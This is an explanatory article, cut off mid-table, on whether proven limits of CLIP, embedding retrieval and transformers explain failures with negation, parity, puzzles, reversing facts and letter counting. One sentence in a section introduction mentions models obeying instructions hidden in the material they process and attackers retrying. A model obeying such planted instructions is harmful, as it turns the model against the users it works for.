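LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP image network to a language model, got much better multiple-choice results than CLIP. Its language model had been trained on far more examples of negation than CLIP's text network, but it also processes the picture and the captions together, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. LLaVA is impractical for searching a large collection of pictures, because it would have to process every picture again for each query.

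### A proof that no ideal CLIP exists

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better data cannot solve the problem. They list four things an ideal system of this type should represent: which objects a picture contains, which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, and negation. They try to prove that a system that represents the first cannot represent any of the others.

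For negation, they set three conditions:

- The caption "not *x*" is less similar to the caption "*x*" than to any other caption.
- A picture of *x* matches "not *x*" less well than it matches the name of some other object.
- "Not *x*" and "not *y*" are more similar to each other than "*x*" and "*y*" are, because many pictures fit both negated captions.

In their proof, Kang and colleagues assume *M* objects whose vectors are spread out as evenly as possible, with each object's caption at the same point as its picture. Every pair of objects then has a similarity of −1/(*M* − 1), and the *M* vectors add up to zero. They then choose the vector for "not *x*" that maximizes its total similarity to the other pictures minus its similarity to the picture of *x*. The result is the vector for *x* with its sign reversed.

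With this vector, "not chair" scores −1 with the picture of a chair and slightly above zero with every other picture, so the first two conditions hold. The third fails because reversing the signs of both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are exactly as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin".

This result is much weaker than the claim that CLIP's geometry prevents it from representing negation. Image search compares captions with pictures, not with other captions, and the proof's solution ranks the pictures correctly. In any dual encoder, reversing the sign of a query's embedding reverses the ranking, so a system that can rank pictures of elephants first can also rank them last.

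The contradiction also disappears if the system has one spare dimension. If *s* is a unit vector perpendicular to all the object vectors, "not *x*" can be represented by (*s* − *x*)/√2. With 101 objects, "not chair" scores −0.71 with the picture of the chair and 0.007 with each of the other pictures. "Not chair" and "not penguin" have a similarity of 0.495, compared with −0.01 for "chair" and "penguin". All three conditions hold. The proof excludes this arrangement because it assumes that "not *x*" must be the vector with the best total, which the conditions don't require.

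### Why negated captions get low scores

A negated caption does have a real disadvantage, because it has to match a great many different pictures. A simplified example shows how large this can be. Take *n* pictures whose vectors are all perpendicular to one another, and suppose the caption "not the first picture" should match all the others equally, with a score of *c*. The squares of a unit vector's scores with perpendicular unit vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so

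(*n* − 1)*c*² ≤ 1, and therefore *c* ≤ 1/√(*n* − 1).

With 101 pictures, the caption can score at most 0.1 with each picture it describes, compared with 1 for a caption that describes a single picture. The ranking can still be right, because the first picture can score zero or less. But a system that accepts only matches above a fixed score would reject every correct picture, and a false caption that resembles a picture could easily outscore a true negated one.

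The example assumes that the pictures' vectors are perpendicular, but real ones aren't. Kang and colleagues cite work showing that CLIP's vectors bunch together. If a shared component gave every pair of pictures a similarity of 0.5, the caption could score 0.5 with every correct picture and 0 with the excluded one, no matter how many correct pictures there were. The low ceiling therefore depends on how training arranges the pictures' vectors as well as on the use of single vectors.

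Kang and colleagues' remedy is a changed design that keeps a vector for each word of the caption and each patch of the picture. It computes the similarity of every word with every patch and gives the resulting table to a small network that produces the score. In the table, fixed patterns replace the rows for words such as "not" and "above". On questions about where objects are, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7%. On NegBench's COCO questions it rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%, and a version trained on artificial pictures did slightly worse than plain CLIP.

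Alhamoud and colleagues had reached 54.4% on the same questions by retraining, without changing the design. They used tens of millions of captions, while Kang and colleagues used only about 20,000 training samples, so retraining isn't necessarily the better method. But the result is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' view that retraining cannot fix the problem.

Later repairs mix the two approaches. *HANCLIP* (2026) combines a curved space with a new training objective and reports that this improves results on negation in four models and preserves search performance. *Not Just What's There* adds modules for negation but keeps CLIP's weights unchanged, because further training can cause a model to lose other abilities.

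### Negation in text search

Text search allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have tested several designs on the same questions. *NevIR* (2023) introduced a test using pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing scores 25%, but a system that ignores negation scores close to zero because it ranks the same document first for both queries.

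In 2023, systems that read the query and the document together did slightly better than guessing, and all other designs did worse. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed those results and also tested newer systems.

| How the system compares query and document | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| One vector each | DPR | 6.5% |
| One vector each | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
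| One vector each | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| One vector per word or part of a word | ColBERTv2 | 12.8% |
| Reading both together | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Reading both together | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model ranks the documents | Qwen2-1.5B | 11.4% |
| Language model ranks the documents | Mistral-7B | 46.3% |
| Language model ranks the documents | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model ranks the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

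The best systems all read the query and the documents together, so the design clearly matters, but training matters a good deal too. Three of the tested systems were built on versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral. Two of them, Promptriever and GritLM, are single-vector systems, and they scored 19.7% and 39.0%. The third, a language model that ranks documents, scored 46.3%. The gap between the two single-vector systems was larger than the gap between GritLM and the language model. ColBERTv2 keeps many vectors per text and still scored below chance, so removing the single-vector bottleneck is not enough by itself to make a system understand negation.

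When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a small single-vector system on NevIR's training examples, its score rose from 11% to 50%. A system that reads both texts together rose from 35% to 71%. Both became worse at ordinary search. The researchers could limit this decline by choosing the version that did best on negation and ordinary search combined, which barely lowered the NevIR scores.

A second test used queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Training the single-vector system on either test did not help it with the other, but training it on both together gave good results on both. The system could therefore represent both kinds of negation once it had examples of each, but it could not generalise from one to the other.

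Only the smaller of the two systems that read both texts together improved on one test after training on the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute this to its size and its joint reading. But Mistral-7B, which is about 30 times as large and also reads everything together, did not show the same improvement, so neither property is enough.

### What a single vector cannot do

The firmest limit on these systems concerns the number of different result lists they can produce. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a system needs if, for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query must rank exactly those *k* first. They require the lowest score in the set to exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. The number of dimensions *d* must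 then satisfy

*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets. The proof shows that the queries for any two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlap, and only a limited number of such balls fit into a space with *d* dimensions.

This limit on expressivity holds for every data set, objective and form of post-training. Negation makes it more relevant, because people who combine "and", "or" and "not" freely can ask for almost any set of documents. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two documents and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Large search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

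Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that dimensions are less of an obstacle than this suggests. The best achievable margin γ for all sets of size *k* is about 1/(2√*k*), and a system can come close to it with a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *n*. For sets of 100, the best margin is about 0.05, so a required margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions. If the margin may be arbitrarily small, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough, or five for sets of two. But the margin that their formula guarantees for 46 documents in five dimensions is around one hundred-millionth, which is too small to be useful in practice.

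Weller and colleagues also built a practical test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers. Single-vector systems struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, the best of these systems ranked less than 60% of the right answers in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the queries and all 46 documents at once.

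The theorem doesn't explain these failures on LIMIT, because the tested systems' vectors had enough dimensions to represent the answers. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of having a network compute them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the tested systems had at least 1,024. Training did not find a network that produces such vectors from text. Even training a system on similar examples only raised the share of answers in its top ten from near zero to 2.8%.

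*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) found the same gap on realistic search tests, where single-vector systems often perform far worse than the arrangement of their document vectors allows. It also proves that learning to turn queries into suitable vectors can be very hard for methods like gradient descent. So a system may still fail after a great deal of training, even when its document vectors permit a solution.

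Search engines can get around much of this by using vectors to find candidates and a language model to reorder them. The language model can then apply the "not", but it cannot recover a document that the first step missed.

### A room with no elephant

Image generators became the best-known example of this failure because anyone could ask for a room with no elephant and see an elephant in the picture. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) cites work showing that Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 tended to draw a pink elephant when told not to. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt.

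*SpaceVLM* (2025) attributes image generators' trouble with negation to CLIP's text encoder, which many of them use. Removing the unwanted concept from the text vector raised accuracy on 107 negated prompts by up to 37% in a generator called GALIP. GALIP receives the whole prompt as one vector, but Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token and has the same trouble, so squeezing the prompt into one vector cannot be the full explanation.

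The part that draws the picture can leave an object out. Many diffusion programs have a separate field, the "negative prompt", for things the user doesn't want. Alhamoud and colleagues used this field with Stable Diffusion to make thousands of pictures without a particular object, and checked them with an object detector. The main difficulty therefore seems to be making the word "no" in an ordinary prompt have the same effect.

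Other repairs leave the generator's architecture unchanged. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* made the elephant fade by shifting values inside two newer generators, SDXL and FLUX. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) edits the text vectors instead and reports better results in four generators, including FLUX.1, without the loss of picture quality that earlier methods often caused.

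These repairs have not made ordinary generators reliable. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (November 2026) tested six of them in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They gave each generator pairs of prompts, one naming a concept and one negating it, and used three image-recognition models to estimate how strongly the concept appeared in each picture. The score is the estimate for the first prompt minus the estimate for the second, so a generator unaffected by negation scores about zero and a perfect one would score 1.

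On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open generators averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led the open generators by a similar margin, but Midjourney v7 had no lead. All these figures understate performance, because the estimates averaged only about 0.64 even when prompts asked the open generators to draw the concept. In a more direct measure, people who looked at pictures from two of the open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, still saw the unwanted concept in 87% of those made from negated prompts.

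Many of the prompts were harder or stranger than a room with no elephant, such as an unopened pitcher plant or pyramids "hidden from view", which a generator can't draw correctly just by leaving something out. On the simpler prompts, results were mixed. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image left out a tiger described as "absent" from a jungle clearing, but all three open generators drew an ambulance for a prompt that specified no ambulance on the road.

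The two leading generators date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Both are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether their lead comes from better training captions, a different architecture, or a language model that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator.

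## Which proven limits of transformers matter once a model can reason in text?

The limit on how many result lists a dual encoder can produce holds regardless of training. Researchers have proved similar limits for the transformers in language models, and one of the best known applies to stacked negations. But these proofs cover only a single forward pass. A model that reasons in text uses many passes, so most of the limits no longer apply if it writes enough.

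### Stacked negations and parity

Putting "it is not the case that" in front of a sentence reverses its truth value. If we do this *n* times to a true sentence, such as "Cats are mammals", the result is true when *n* is even and false when *n* is odd. Three negations make it false, and a fourth makes it true again. If true is +1 and false is −1, the value of the whole sentence is (−1)ⁿ.

A network could get this version right from the length of the sentence alone. The problem is harder if the stack also contains phrases that change nothing, such as "it is the case that". If we write 1 for a negation and 0 for a neutral phrase, 1011 stands for a stack with three negations, which makes a true sentence false. Deciding whether such sentences are true is the parity problem, so the network can't ignore any symbol.

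*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves two results about parity. The first assumes hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, fixing a small share of the input symbols, say 1%, can make the output depend on only a limited number of the others, however long the input is. The heads attend to the fixed symbols and leave most of the rest unread. On long inputs with these symbols fixed, the network computes parity no better than chance.

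Real language models use soft attention, which mixes information from all positions, and Hahn's result for it is weaker. Changing one symbol in an input of *n* symbols changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. As inputs get longer, the probabilities that a transformer with fixed weights assigns to the two parity answers therefore approach those of a guess. The proof assumes that a small change in a layer's input makes only a proportionately small change in its output. It also leaves open whether the more probable answer could still be right every time. According to Hahn, proving that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

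Hahn himself made the connection to negation, writing that a transformer that can't compute parity can't evaluate logical formulas accurately either. But he added that his results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations of real-world NLP systems", because for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that handles every input up to that length. He also noted that people find deeply nested sentences very hard, which may be why ordinary language contains so few of them.

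### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose the weights of a small two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) in three steps for inputs of any length.

1. An attention head averages over all the symbols, which gives *k*/*n*.
2. A feed-forward network compares this with each position's number and marks position *k*.
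3. Two more heads look for the mark, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if *k* is odd and negative if it is even.

In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, this network always gave the right answer, but with very low confidence. For even *n*, its output before conversion to a probability has magnitude 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* is a constant. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 50.004%. This fits Hahn's soft-attention result, which limits confidence rather than accuracy.

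Chiang and Cholak could also make the network as confident as they liked with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed spread and so can magnify a tiny difference. This breaks Hahn's assumption about small changes. But the method works fully only without the small constant that software always includes in practice to prevent division by zero.

The construction shows that the right weights exist, but when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of the same shape on parity, using many different settings, every attempt failed. When they started from their own solution and slightly changed one crucial weight, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had little chance of returning the weight to its original value.

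### Why training misses the solution

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that this fragility is unavoidable. It measures a function's sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For an input of *n* symbols, the sensitivity is *n* for parity, grows only like √*n* for a majority vote, and is 1 for "What is the first symbol?"

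They prove that if a transformer computes a function whose sensitivity grows in proportion to *n*, then on long enough inputs even tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its answers. Such solutions are isolated points among the possible weight settings, so gradient descent, which moves in small steps, is unlikely to reach them. The theorem also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, since a very slightly inaccurate solution can work for 20 symbols but fail at 200.

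In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 symbols, small changes to the weights of transformers trained on parity altered the output steadily more as the strings got longer. For functions less sensitive to their input, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew with length. Some networks did learn parity at 25 symbols, so learning it on short inputs is difficult but not impossible. The theorem covers transformers that read in both directions, like BERT, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it.

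Recurrent networks learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer strings, because they can store one value and flip it whenever a 1 arrives. So parity in a single pass is a good example of a difficulty that comes from the transformer's design. But ELMo, a recurrent network, failed on simple negation just as BERT did, so that failure needs a different explanation.

### The ceiling on a single pass

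A more general limit comes from comparing transformers with circuits. A threshold gate checks whether at least a fixed number of its inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the longest chain of gates stays the same length as the input grows, and the total number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Such circuits can do many things at once but only a few in sequence.

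Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice. The limit arises because each layer processes all positions in parallel and the number of layers is fixed. This parallelism also makes transformers quick to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

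Most complexity theorists believe that many problems lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, a single pass cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly for all input sizes, track the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or evaluate every formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

Stacked negation on its own is in TC⁰. One row of gates can check whether the number of negations is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on. The next step adds the odd-numbered results and subtracts the even-numbered ones. Three negations give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 (odd), and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 (even). As Hahn and Rofin point out, the TC⁰ limit therefore can't explain why transformers find parity hard. For stacked negations, the main obstacle in a single pass is learnability rather than expressivity.

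All these results concern inputs that can grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may solve problems outside TC⁰ when the inputs are small enough. They also say that their proof does not apply when a model can read its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

### How written steps raise the ceiling

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) later worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the input length *n*.

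| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as parity or the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

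*The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified layer normalisation.*

Written tokens work as memory. Each pass computes one step and writes down the result, which the next pass uses to compute the following step. This allows as many sequential steps as there are tokens, without adding layers to the network. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related proof that, with a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise need more layers as they grew. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer can simulate any computer program if the amount of text is unlimited.

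To track whether the number of 1s in the string 1011 is odd or even, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one word for each symbol. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next symbol. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step then stays below a fixed bound however long the string is, so the obstacle to learning also goes away. When they trained a transformer to write these steps, its solutions remained robust to small changes in the weights even for strings of around 300 symbols.

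A model that reasons in text can still be limited by how much it has to write. Handling a stack of 50 negations this way takes about 50 intermediate words. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, given standard assumptions, a chain of thought is too short for some problems if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites minimum lengths for several other problems. These limits can matter for a deployed model because developers often restrict its output to save time and money. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would often be impractical.

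### Learning to use the extra steps

These theorems concern what transformers can compute, not what they can learn to compute through training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied what post-training adds by training small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits. In 25% of the training examples, a full set of intermediate results preceded the answer, and the other 75% gave the answer immediately.

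During pre-training, the models learned to produce both kinds of reply in about these proportions. The long replies were right and the short ones were guesses, so replies sampled from the models were right about 62.5% of the time. But when the researchers always took the most likely next token, the model gave the short reply, and its accuracy stayed at 50% even after almost 13 million training examples.

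Training then switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. After relatively few further examples, accuracy reached 100%, and the typical reply grew from one token to 50. Replies grew because long ones were right more often and so earned more of the reward.

A short calculation shows how fast this can happen. Let *p* be the share of long replies. They are always right and the others are right half the time, so among the correct replies the share of long ones is

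*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

If each round of training imitates only the correct replies, the share of long replies rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the long reply becomes the most likely one once its share passes about a third, so in this idealised case one round is enough.

The researchers attribute the failure in pre-training to a shortage of examples rather than to the network's size or depth. With only 11 or 12 bits, pre-training alone eventually taught the models parity. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early in pre-training, and the researchers' proof, which covers a simplified model, requires that worked examples not be extremely rare. This fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out what pre-training has supplied, since the models could already compute parity in writing but rarely did so. The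 researchers saw similar behaviour with multiplication, and with Llama models on school and competition mathematics.

The theorems about a single forward pass still hold after reinforcement learning, but they no longer determine what the model can do for a user, because it has learned to take 50 passes.

### Nested negation in GPT-5.4

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nested negation in commercial models that can answer with or without reasoning. They wrote 350 groups of five related questions, and a model passed a group only if it got all five right. Fifty of the groups dealt with nested negation. One question puts "cats are mammals" under three negations, so the right answer is "No".

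| GPT-5.4: groups passed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Faulty "if" arguments | 84% | 98% |
| Basic logic with "if" and "not" | 86% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |

The jump from 50% to 94% is what we would expect if written steps help a model track negations. But the theorems don't explain the 50%, because they concern stacks that grow without limit and these questions have only two or three negations. A network with dozens of layers has more than enough layers for that. The scoring may also exaggerate the failure. If the model got one question wrong in each failed group, it answered 90% of the questions correctly.

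Some of the errors may come from the wording, because questions that begin "Is it not the case that…?" can be read as rhetorical, like the questions about probability words. Gu and Chen checked every question by hand for logic and grammar but did not separately study how natural the questions sounded to people.

Telling GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised the share of all groups it passed only from 60.3% to 61.7%, while the model's built-in reasoning setting raised it to 85.4%. For GPT-5.4, the step-by-step instruction made no overall difference. This suggests that extra text helps most when a model has been trained to use it, although Gu and Chen don't give separate figures for nested negation with the step-by-step instruction.

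Reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much worse at questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions and was wrong every time. Without reasoning, it did so only five times. More steps give a model more computing power but don't guarantee that it uses that power well.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

If written steps can raise the ceiling so far, models trained to reason should be able to follow long procedures. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that such models broke down on surprisingly small puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

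- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks it takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places.
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

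"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero for both. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, and in River Crossing at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The paper suggests that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

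Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. One objection was that some puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the scoring counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection and gives the general rule. If the boat holds *k* people, a solution exists only when *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs.

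Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could write the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. The program is a textbook example that they had probably seen many times.

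The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but output length doesn't explain the main result. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In a revised version from November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks the first failure typically comes around move 40. A model that had only cut its list short would have made correct moves until it stopped, so early stopping probably doesn't explain most of these failures.

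The revision dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. It also tested whether random choice of tokens had caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles when it always took the most likely token, and 18.2% with random choice, so randomness was not the cause. The finding that reasoning models of early 2025 failed on fairly small puzzles still holds despite the criticism, but we can't infer from it how models trained since then would do.

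The evidence that the failures reflect a fundamental limit is much weaker. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move is easy to work out, and the theory of chain of thought implies that a transformer can follow such a procedure if it writes down enough of its state. The prompt required only a list of moves, without the position of the disks after each one. A model that writes only moves has to reconstruct the position from the list before every new move, so it loses part of the benefit of writing. Small errors can also build up over hundreds of moves.

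Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggested a cause unrelated to architecture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, perhaps because larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) analyses the same four puzzles and also treats the ceiling as a matter of learnability, which it relates to how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are possible at each point, and how quickly solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows.

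## What became of other limits predicted from how models work?

People have also explained failures other than those with negation and puzzles by how language models work. Models have failed to reverse facts they had learned, miscounted the letters in a word, done worse when the right answer was unlikely text, invented facts, and obeyed instructions hidden in the material they were processing. Better training or written reasoning has removed or reduced the first four errors, at least in some models. Making models obey hidden instructions less often may not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying.

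### "A is B" but not "B is A"

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't reverse a fact in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then tested whether the model could give the description from the name, and the name from the description.

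| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

On the reversed questions, the model assigned no higher probability to the right name than to a random one. This failure is more complete than the one with negation, where "not" usually moved the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. The result did not change with larger models, other training settings, more data or extra facts stated in both orders.

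But when the prompt itself contained the fact, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96% of the time. The network could therefore reverse a fact, but it couldn't retrieve one from its weights in the direction it hadn't been trained on.

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation based on the training objective. A training step on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to predict B from A, but it doesn't reward the model for being able to predict A from B later.

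They also found signs of the problem in GPT-4. When they asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when given her name. Because GPT-4 had already got all of these pairs right in the other direction, the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. Post-training might have made GPT-4 reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama base models showed the same pattern.

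Later work supports explaining the reversal curse by the training objective and data. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A different fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data alone is enough to overcome the curse, even in a one-layer transformer, which is hard to reconcile with a limit set by the architecture.

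These repairs may not teach models the general principle that a fact can be read both ways. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity it will later have to name, and the model seems to store the two directions separately. A model also shouldn't reverse every sentence, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, the fact that a cat is an animal doesn't mean that any given animal is a cat.

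The reversal curse disappears when training covers both directions, but persists when a model learns a fact in one order by ordinary next-token prediction. Huge training sets state famous facts in both orders, but Golovneva and colleagues note that most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. In the commercial models of 2026, the error therefore probably now affects mainly obscure facts, though the 2026 papers studied training methods, not those models.

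Written reasoning helps less with reversing facts than it does with parity. A model can reverse a fact once it has written it down, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it has to produce the name Tom Cruise before it can write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A web search could supply that sentence.

### Letters inside tokens

"Strawberry" contains three Rs, but even the largest models used to answer that it had two. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that many people blame tokenisation for this error. The network receives a vector for each token rather than the letters themselves. The input format is part of the architecture, so this is an argument from architecture, and it predicts that models will keep miscounting letters as long as their input is tokens.

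In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to reply with only the number (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*). DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model as V3, wrote out the word letter by letter before answering and counted reliably.

R1 also takes tokens as input, so that format doesn't make the task impossible. R1 had different post-training and could also write intermediate steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Tokenisation also explains the example less well than it first appears. Kalai and colleagues give D/EEP/SEE/K as the way a model might split the word, which leaves the only D in a token of its own. To count the Ds, a model would only have to rule out a D in the other three tokens.

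A model can spell out a word only if it has learned which letters each token stands for. Training text gives it some chances to learn this, and larger models seem to learn it better. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) studied models with about 7 billion parameters because models with about 3 billion had failed to spell out single tokens accurately enough in preliminary trials.

Tokenisation also explains errors in locating letters better than errors in counting them. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting a letter depended strongly on how many times it occurred, and less on how the tokeniser split the word. For locating a letter, the length of the token containing it mattered most. Counting therefore seems to be difficult partly for reasons other than the input format.

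Spelling bee embeddings, a small change to the architecture, add information about a token's first 16 bytes (16 letters in plain English) to its usual vector. With this change, models with 40 million to 800 million parameters got better at spelling and at standard benchmarks, and they could count the Rs in "strawberry". The paper on these embeddings accepts that ordinary models can learn spelling from enough data, and argues only that they learn it less efficiently.

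The original error has largely disappeared when models reason first and the words are short. It may well survive in models that answer at once, or in long strings of letters. *Embers of Autoregression* reports that GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Tokenisation doesn't explain why GPT-4 overcounted. The proposed explanation is that "30" occurs much more often in ordinary text than "29".

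### When the right answer is unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* argues that a system trained to predict internet text will favor common text, even in tasks where the answer's frequency should not matter. It predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the input or the right answer was likely text. Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported these predictions. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

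| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more common | Accuracy, less common |
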